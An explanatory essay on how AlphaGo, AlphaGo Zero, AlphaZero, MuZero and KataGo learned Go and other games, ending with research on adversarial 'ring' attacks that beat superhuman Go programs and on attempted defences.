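AlphaGo's move 37 in game two was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually make this move on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. This leaves the opponent more territory along the side, which most strong players would have considered too generous. Some people watching wondered whether Aja Huang, the DeepMind scientist who placed AlphaGo's stones, had put it on the wrong point, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026).

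The first-hand source for the famous figure of 1 in 10,000 is a post that Hassabis wrote for Google just after the match. It gives this as the chance that a human would have played the move, "based on our data". The number came from the imitation policy network, so it estimates how often the strong amateurs in the KGS games would choose that point in that position. It does not measure how good the move was or how often professionals would play it. Someone choosing at random among the 325 empty points would have played the move about 30 times as often, so the network had learned that people avoid such moves.

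Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high average evaluation for the search to override such a low prior. In a long search, however, a small advantage over the alternatives is enough if it lasts. Suppose the main alternative had a prior of 0.3, the constant *c* was 5, and the two moves finished with half of the visits each. Under the selection rule, move 37's average evaluation would have to be higher by about 3/√*N*, where *N* is the number of simulations. That is 0.095 after 1,000 simulations but only 0.0095 after 100,000, equal to about half a percentage point in the chance of winning.

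Move 37 is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond the play it had imitated. But the move can't be attributed to self-play alone, because rollouts also contributed to the evaluations.

The move also seems to have been sound. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. Hassabis credits AlphaGo with "incredible foresight", because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. AlphaGo probably did not foresee that sequence, since Silver said it looked ahead about 50 moves. A value network can learn that a certain kind of position tends to lead to a win without working out the moves that get there.

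### Move 78

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game four. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre. Google's post gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance.

AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake from which it never recovered. According to Hassabis's tweets, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79. The estimate "dived" only at move 87, four AlphaGo turns later.

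The low probability of move 78 explains only part of this. It may be why AlphaGo had searched little beyond that move in advance. But once the stone was on the board, every simulation started from a position that included it, so AlphaGo must have misjudged the continuations.

There was a good answer to Lee's move 78. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, went over the game and became convinced that the move did not work, as Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after it, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020).

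IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day so they could look for a bug, but they found none. In a talk at Leiden University in June 2016, Huang suggested two causes. One was a horizon effect, meaning that the correct answer lay too deep in the search tree. The other was a weakness in the value network, because its training set had too few similar positions. Huang's slide phrased both as questions, according to forum notes collected under wineandgolover's *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The two causes could also have acted together. If the value network misjudges a type of position, the error persists until the search reaches positions the network judges correctly, which would fit the late drop at move 87.

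Huang said the latest version handled the position correctly, and the notes suggest this was mostly because of more training. That fixed one known failure but gave little evidence about others. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses remained in AlphaGo's network.

### Why AlphaGo won by so little

AlphaGo often led by only a few points, and some of its moves looked slack to professionals. Both result from its reward, which ignored the margin of victory.

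Suppose one move wins by 20 points 85% of the time, and another wins by 1.5 points 90% of the time. Both lose by 10 points otherwise. The first gains 15.5 points on average and the second only 0.35, so a player who wanted the most points would choose the first. Under AlphaGo's reward, the first is worth 0.70 and the second 0.80, so AlphaGo would choose the second. Late in a game that is almost won, many moves have nearly the same chance of winning, and the reward doesn't favor the one that keeps the most territory.

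At move 58 of game five, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, which looked like another blunder. Fan found in the data that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The dead stones then made a large move at the bottom of the board possible, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70%. It reached 92% at move 144, although the lead in points was still small.

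Fan, however, called the exchange foolish for a player seeking the best move, and thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game. AlphaGo's steady estimate doesn't prove him wrong, because its estimate had also stayed high for several moves after its mistake in game four.

Narrow wins also make a program's strength hard to judge. Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues* reports that after the first game against Lee, Redmond was unsure whether AlphaGo had improved since October or had changed its style to match its opponent. AlphaGo's networks received no information about who the opponent was, but a program that gains nothing from a larger win can seem only slightly stronger than whoever it beats.

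### What experts had expected

For decades, forecasts of when a computer would beat top Go players had been cautious. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in *Wired* that a win without a handicap was perhaps ten years away. The best programs then needed a head start of about three stones to compete with top professionals.

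Even after Fan's defeat, many experts thought Lee would win. Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Hassabis wrote that the result surprised everyone, including DeepMind. One reason for the surprise was that outsiders had seen only the October games, and the version that played in Seoul was much stronger.

Between the two matches, in a February 2016 blog post titled *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage questioned how sudden the advance was. He considered the win over Fan impressive but somewhat less surprising in context, because Go programs had been improving for years and DeepMind had put unusual amounts of hardware and effort into the problem.

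The published ratings support part of this argument. On a single machine, AlphaGo was rated slightly below Fan, so the extra hardware in the version that beat him may have turned an even match into a clear win. But even with one GPU, AlphaGo was rated above earlier programs, so better methods must account for much of the improvement, though it took a well-funded team to develop them and train the networks.

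### Later matches and human play

Later games soon removed any doubt that AlphaGo could consistently beat the best humans. A newer version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all 60 less than 5% of the time. In 2017 Master also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

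Professionals had already begun to copy AlphaGo. Some tried the early three-three invasion, in which a player enters a corner beneath an opponent's stone, on the point three lines from both edges. Traditional teaching held that this gave the opponent too much strength on the outside. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that these experiments had not yet led to consistent wins, perhaps because players did not know how best to follow up the moves.

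Later evidence points to a real improvement in human play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns and compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these became more closely associated with good decisions.

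The timing suggests that the programs caused the change, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. Because a Go program did the scoring, a professional who memorized a program's usual openings would score better even without understanding the game more deeply.

Lee retired in 2019 and described AI as an opponent nobody could defeat. In a statement for the match's tenth anniversary in 2026, he called AlphaGo a "definitive preview of the AI era". Lee had said that move 37 convinced him AlphaGo was creative. In the Fast Company Middle East interview, Hassabis also called the move creative, but "not true out-of-the-box creativity", which he said would require an AI to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go.

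## Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie in 2017, started by imitating people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random weights and learned from no human games, so it lacked the imitation stage that had given AlphaGo sensible moves to search. REINFORCE could in principle start from random play, but it assigns a game's single result to every move. AlphaGo Zero instead found better moves by searching, then trained its network to predict them.

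### Search results as training targets

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability *p* for each move and a value *v* between −1 and +1 for the player whose turn it is. Silver and colleagues trained it by repeating five steps:

1. The program plays both sides. Before each move, it runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the current network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
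2. The share of visits each move receives becomes its search probability, *π*. The program chooses its move from these probabilities.
3. When the game ends, a scoring routine determines the winner. Every position in the game gets a label *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. The training program draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*.
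5. The updated network guides the searches in later games.

Step 4 uses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second, summed over all moves *a*, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The last is a regularization term, a small constant *c* times the sum of the squares of all the weights *θ*, which makes the network less likely to memorize its examples.

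Suppose the player to move won the game, but the network's value was only 0.2. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Suppose also that the search gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the network gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second term is −(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.99. The total is about 1.63 before the regularisation term. Training can't bring this to zero, because the search divides its visits among three moves, and even a network that matched it exactly would have a second term of about 0.80.

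With softmax probabilities, a training step changes the preferences for the three moves in proportion to *π* − *p*, which is +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. It adjusts every move, including those the program did not play. If the program had played the second move and won, REINFORCE would have made that move more likely, but AlphaGo Zero's rule makes it less likely because the search shifted probability from it to the first move.

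The winner doesn't appear in the second term, so results affect the move probabilities only indirectly, by training the value output that guides later searches.

Silver and colleagues say that the search in this method usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone. However, the search can favour a bad move when it relies on wrong value estimates, and the value output still has to learn from one result per game. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore goes too far in *Eric Jang* (2026) when he writes that the method sidesteps the credit assignment problem because the search suggests a strictly better action at every move.

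### Evaluation and improvement

The procedure is a form of policy iteration, a method that dates to Ronald Howard's work in 1960. Policy evaluation estimates how good each state is under the current policy. Policy improvement then uses those estimates to find a better policy, and the two steps repeat.

AlphaGo Zero uses search to train both its policy and its value output. Search improves the policy because looking ahead can raise the probability of a good move from the network's 0.4 to 0.7. If training then raises the network's own probability for that move from 0.4 to 0.5, the next search needs fewer simulations to settle on it and can use more to examine what follows. Search also chooses the moves in the games that train the value output, as it did in AlphaGo Lee's training.

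If a table could hold the exact value of every state, each round of policy iteration would leave the policy at least as good as before. A neural network only approximates these values, so its policy can get worse. Silver and colleagues therefore tested the network after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best version so far. They used the new version to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. An equally strong version would pass by luck about 2% of the time.

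Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the method at Facebook and reported the results in *ELF OpenGo*. Their program learned good moves in the middle of the game and in the endgame at nearly the same rate, perhaps because the same weights handle both. One might have expected it to learn the last moves first and then work backwards, since the winner is easiest to predict near the end.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

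In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the match in Seoul, using 4 TPUs while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The three days of training took a lot of computation. At 0.4 seconds per move and roughly 200 moves per game, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take about 12 years, so around 1,500 games must have been running at any time.

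The researchers then trained a network with twice as many blocks of layers on 29 million games over 40 days. They rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware for playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
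| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | Not given | 3,055 |

In a separate match with two hours per player, the 40-day version beat Master 89–11.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points, so it still depended heavily on looking ahead. But its network alone was almost as strong as the full AlphaGo Fan program with search. AlphaGo Fan's policy network was rated only 1,517 without search. Training had therefore given the new network much of the strength that earlier versions got from searching during the game.

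A better network design also contributed. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, making very deep networks easier to train. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Lee had neither, so its 100–0 loss to AlphaGo Zero can't show how much the human games mattered.

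Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. But it also kept the handcrafted inputs and the rollouts, so the 327-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of human games either.

As a control, Silver and colleagues used a network of the same design, trained only on the KGS games. With search added, it was stronger than the self-play program at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of training. The control remained better at predicting human moves, picking the professional's move in 54.3% of test positions, compared with 49.0% for the three-day AlphaGo Zero and 51.3% for the 40-day version.

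Silver and colleagues write that the control also predicted the winners of professional games better, but the mean squared errors they list show that it did worse, at 0.207 against 0.177 for the three-day self-play network. The experiment is good evidence that self-play beats imitation alone, but it did not test imitation followed by self-play, which was how Master learned.

AlphaGo Zero trained without professional games, but in positions taken from them it chose the professional's move about half the time. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, like a beginner. By 19 hours its games showed a basic grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. During training it also found several standard corner sequences, and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known.

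Ladders came much later in training, although they are among the first things people learn. A single distant stone can decide a ladder, so judging one requires looking many moves ahead. Tian and colleagues' program never fully mastered them.

### What DeepMind still supplied

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that they did build in:

- the exact rules, which the search used to find the legal moves and the position that each one leads to;
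- the Tromp–Taylor scoring rules;
- the geometry of the board, because the network takes in a 19 by 19 grid and applies the same filters everywhere on it;
- the symmetry of the game, which they used during both training and search.

The inputs shrank from AlphaGo Fan's 48 grids to 17. Sixteen show each player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, and one shows whose turn it is. The researchers also dropped the ban on filling one's own eyes, which all previous programs had used.

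The rules were the most valuable item on the list because they gave the program a perfect simulator. It could try any line of play and compute the exact position that would result. The network design also reflected human choices, but these came from image recognition, not from knowledge of Go.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its program, AlphaZero, does not use symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction. It predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, so that a draw can count as zero. It also skips the 55% test and always generates games with the latest network.

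The researchers used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games. AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under two hours, and AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. In matches of 100 games, it scored 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40 at Go.

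AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Like AlphaGo, it relied on a selective search.

Chess programmers disputed whether the match had been fair to Stockfish. Both programs had one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. Stockfish also had only 1 GB of memory for its hash table, which stores results for positions already examined. At its usual speed it would examine about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, far more than the table could hold. The hardware was also difficult to compare, since Stockfish ran on 64 ordinary processor threads and AlphaZero on four TPUs.

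*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a later match of 1,000. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero took 57% of the points. That is down from 64% in the first match, but the record is still too lopsided for luck to explain.

AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network from random weights for each game. People had to supply each game's rules and decide how to represent its board and moves. The chess network that beat Stockfish could not play Go, and nothing it learned helped the shogi network.

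### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero could look ahead only because it had the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a model that their program, MuZero, learned from experience. The model has three parts:

- The representation function turns what the program observes, such as the board or a video game screen, into a set of numbers that the researchers call a hidden state.
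- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function gives the move probabilities and the value for a hidden state.

MuZero applies the dynamics function three times to look three moves ahead. The search otherwise works much as it does in AlphaZero. During training, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and feeds in the next five actions the player took. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predictions at each step match the search probabilities, the rewards and the later results.

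The hidden state needs to hold only the information that helps predict rewards, values and moves, so it doesn't have to describe the board. This makes the model much easier to learn than one that has to predict every pixel of a screen.

MuZero gets some information about the rules, although Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as having no knowledge of them. It receives the list of legal moves in the current position, but not in the hypothetical positions in its search. During training, the game software also enforces the rules and provides the result. MuZero soon learns to give illegal moves low probabilities because they never occur in its games.

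MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go, with a smaller network. It trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but its play kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long. It did as well as a program that had the exact rules. The longer searches were a demanding test because small errors in the learned model could have built up over long lines of play.

MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games, which give rewards throughout play. On a scale where human testers score 100%, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program. Looking ahead helped much less than in Go, and searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the model was less accurate for Atari.

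A second version learned from less experience by searching old positions again with the latest network, which gave it new training targets without playing more games. It reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action, so it isn't designed for situations where chance matters. The method also doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

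### Rebuilding the programs for less

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code or its trained networks, so other groups had to rebuild the method to study it. Tian and colleagues trained their open-source version on 2,000 GPUs. It played about 20 million games over 16 days and reached superhuman strength after 9 days. An earlier prototype, about 150 Elo points weaker than the final version, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

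Tian and colleagues compared all versions of their rebuilt program with one another and found periods in which it got worse. A rating that compares each version only with the one before can hide losses to older versions. AlphaGo Zero was probably less exposed to this problem, because its ratings included games against older programs and weak new versions failed the 55% test.

Much of the computation turned out to be unnecessary. David Wu's open-source program KataGo also starts from random play and learns without outside games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed Tian and colleagues' program after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. Tian and colleagues' program took 74 GPU-years, and AlphaZero took 41 TPU-years. KataGo became one of the strongest Go programs available, although *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022)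 describes ways to beat it.

Wu removed one group of techniques at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Specific to Go | Training time without it |
|---|---|---:|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | No | 1.60 times |
| Extra inputs, such as ladders, and quicker endings to games | Yes | 1.55 times |
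| Mixing long and short searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then correcting the targets | No | 1.25 times |

Predicting ownership helps with credit assignment. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the final owner of each point shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't.

Mixing long and short searches helps because training the value output requires many finished games, while training the move probabilities requires searches long enough to improve on the network's own choices. Early in training, KataGo used 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and learned move probabilities only from the 600-simulation searches. This averages 225 simulations per turn, so the same computation produced about 2.7 times as many games as using 600 on every turn.

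Multiplying the six factors gives a saving of about 9 times, not 50. Wu suspects that the test runs, which lasted about two days, were too short to show the full benefit, and that better engineering explains some of the rest. The two Go-specific techniques account for a factor of about 2.6. Human knowledge of the game was no longer necessary, but it still considerably reduced the computation needed for learning.

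*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied how the compute needed for training depends on the difficulty of the game. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex works on boards of any size, and an existing program played it perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could compare the networks with perfect play. On a 9 by 9 board, a network trained on one consumer GPU reached practically perfect play in just under three hours. Training for the whole study took about 500 GPU-hours.

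In Hex, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. Making the board one cell wider multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that trend continued from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, perfect play would need about 280 million times as much computation. Nobody has shown that the trend extends that far or that Go follows it, but it illustrates how a program can be far better than any human and still far from perfect.

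Jones also found that training and search can replace each other. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about one fifteenth of the search. A developer who expects to use a program heavily may therefore save money by training it for longer.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may not have used computation efficiently. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) studied two simpler board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train a large network and stop long before it finishes improving. If this also applies to Go, DeepMind could have built stronger programs in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. But those networks would have been slower to run, which matters when time per move is limited.

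By 2026 one person could attempt the whole project. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, rebuilt a program of this kind with AI coding tools. He told Dwarkesh Patel that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now needs only "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". According to the AutoGo website, the program learned from self-play and draws on AlphaGo Zero and KataGo.

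Jang says in *AutoGo* that the best model so far "plays OK" but misjudges which groups of stones are alive, so the project is not yet evidence that a few thousand dollars can produce a superhuman player. Jang blames the Tromp–Taylor rules used in training, which count every stone left on the board as alive. Two people would end the game once they agreed that a hopelessly surrounded group was dead, but under these rules a player has to capture it.

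## Weaknesses found in superhuman Go programs

Jang's small program misjudges which groups of stones are alive. KataGo has a version of the same weakness, even though it is far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program in 2022 to look for flaws in KataGo. The second program learned to beat KataGo in almost every game, though it can lose to amateurs.

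### Training an opponent against a fixed target

In self-play, both sides improve together. Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained only its opponent, the adversary. Like AlphaZero, the adversary chose moves with a network and a tree search, but its search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo would make. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, and during a game the adversary could only place stones or pass.

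The adversary's network started with random weights, so it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers began with an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. They then gradually let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won with a trick that had little to do with good play. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp–Taylor rules KataGo got no points for territory that still contained those stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

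### The ring attack

The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a deeper flaw. The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group with stones that link up in a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it by filling its last liberties, the empty points next to its stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere, usually while estimating its own chance of winning at above 99%. Often this estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, which decides the game.

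The adversary ran 600 simulations per move. Its results against KataGo without the patch were:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, since each covers only 50 games, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

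More search is only a partial remedy, because the network's error persists until the search reaches the capture, and search depth grows slowly as simulations increase. If a search split its attention equally among three moves at every turn, going from 4,096 simulations to ten million would let it look only about seven moves further ahead. KataGo can lose the ring irreversibly many moves before its estimate of its winning chances drops, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. AlphaGo's estimate also fell late in its loss to Lee.

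### People and other programs

Humans can learn the attack. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the first person to do so was Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine played without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on KGS. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

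The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against Tian and colleagues' program. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its opponent's, and a player that loses to amateurs should win essentially none of these games. Pelrine, playing the attack himself, beat Leela Zero while it ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other people have used the method against the programs FineArt and Sai. A separate group trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, and that opponent won 65% of games when the copy used 800 simulations.

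### Why rings are hard to judge

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between nearby points. The network could count a long group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round, and the network can then count the same liberties again.

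Suppose a ring with five liberties is in a race against an enemy group with seven, and whichever runs out first is captured. The ring loses, but if the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets ten and rates the ring as winning.

Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A shortcut that fails only on those rings is almost always right, so self-play does little to push the network toward a more complicated rule. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly the cause of the misjudgement. As evidence, he found that breaking the ring consistently removes the misjudgement, even when the inner group stays surrounded. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. A few of the network's internal signals differed sharply between the two, and later training on ring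 positions changed the same signals.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that ran 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring of stones.

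Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from any two points on the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained this program from scratch by self-play. It was weaker than KataGo, but they estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

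They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 network | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
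| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | "Atari" attack, with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | "Atari" attack, with a long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under that rule and receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

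The defences made attacks harder. The atari attack almost stopped working when the defender searched more, whereas the original ring attack quickly began to work at higher search levels during its training. But training the atari attack took less than 5% of the computation used to train its target, and training the adversary that won 42% of its games took 26%. A human player sees only minor differences between the rings and finds them all about equally easy to defend against.

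Training KataGo to defend against known attacks took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversary took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest defences that keep updating the program while an attacker is probing it.

Wu is less hopeful about covering every case with examples. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the research problem "still unsolved". Rings can differ in size, liberties, eyes and the groups around them, and a combination that was missing from training may still fool the network.

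KataGo has since changed its architecture as well. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. A later announcement, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, credits the new networks with stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues' results don't show how the 2026 networks would fare against an adversary trained to beat them, because the newest official KataGo network they attacked was from May 2024. Still, their own transformer also lost, which is a reason not to expect the new architecture to solve the problem by itself.

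### Architecture, self-play or learning in general

The transformer result is strong evidence that convolution alone doesn't cause the weakness. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when it used 512 simulations. A much deeper transformer might do better, but Wu's liberty-counting explanation is incomplete unless transformers learn a similar shortcut in another way.

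In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives a more general explanation that would apply to any network. Players judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent holds. This rule of thumb usually works but fails for some groups that loop back on themselves, where two apparently false eyes can keep the whole group alive. A network that has learned from ordinary groups could make the same mistake.

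Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. All the programs known to fall for the ring attack trained largely by self-play, and an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. A shortage of such examples in training can't fully explain the problem either, because KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on many old ones.

In the nine-round experiment, later versions of KataGo still beat all the earlier adversaries, partly because their training data still included the old games. One commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had wrongly predicted that, in such training, the network would learn to avoid rings in one corner, then lose this ability while learning to avoid them in another. However, what the later versions learned did not carry over to new attacks.

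This points to a weakness in how networks generalize, and evidence from image classifiers supports that explanation. They learn from labelled pictures without any self-play, yet small changes chosen to mislead them can make them fail. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can alter an image almost freely, while a Go opponent has to reach the bad position through legal moves. Self-play probably explains why the ring weakness survived KataGo's original training, and poor generalization probably explains why it kept returning in new forms. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a varied population of opponents, such as AlphaStar's league, as a possible remedy. It would be useful to test this by attacking a strong Go program trained that way.

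### Average and worst-case strength

A program's average strength depends on which opponents it usually meets. If it plays a share *w*(*o*) of its games against opponent *o* and wins with probability *p*(*o*), its average win rate is Σ *w*(*o*) *p*(*o*). Its worst-case strength is the smallest *p*(*o*) over all possible opponents. If one game in 10,000 is against someone who knows the ring attack, losing every such game lowers the average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points but reduces the worst case to zero.

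A player using the equilibrium strategy would average at least zero against anyone, but KataGo averaged about −0.95 against the adversary at 4,096 simulations, where −1 means losing every game. Elo ratings can't describe the adversary's strength, because its 97.3% win rate would place it more than 600 points above KataGo, but it loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

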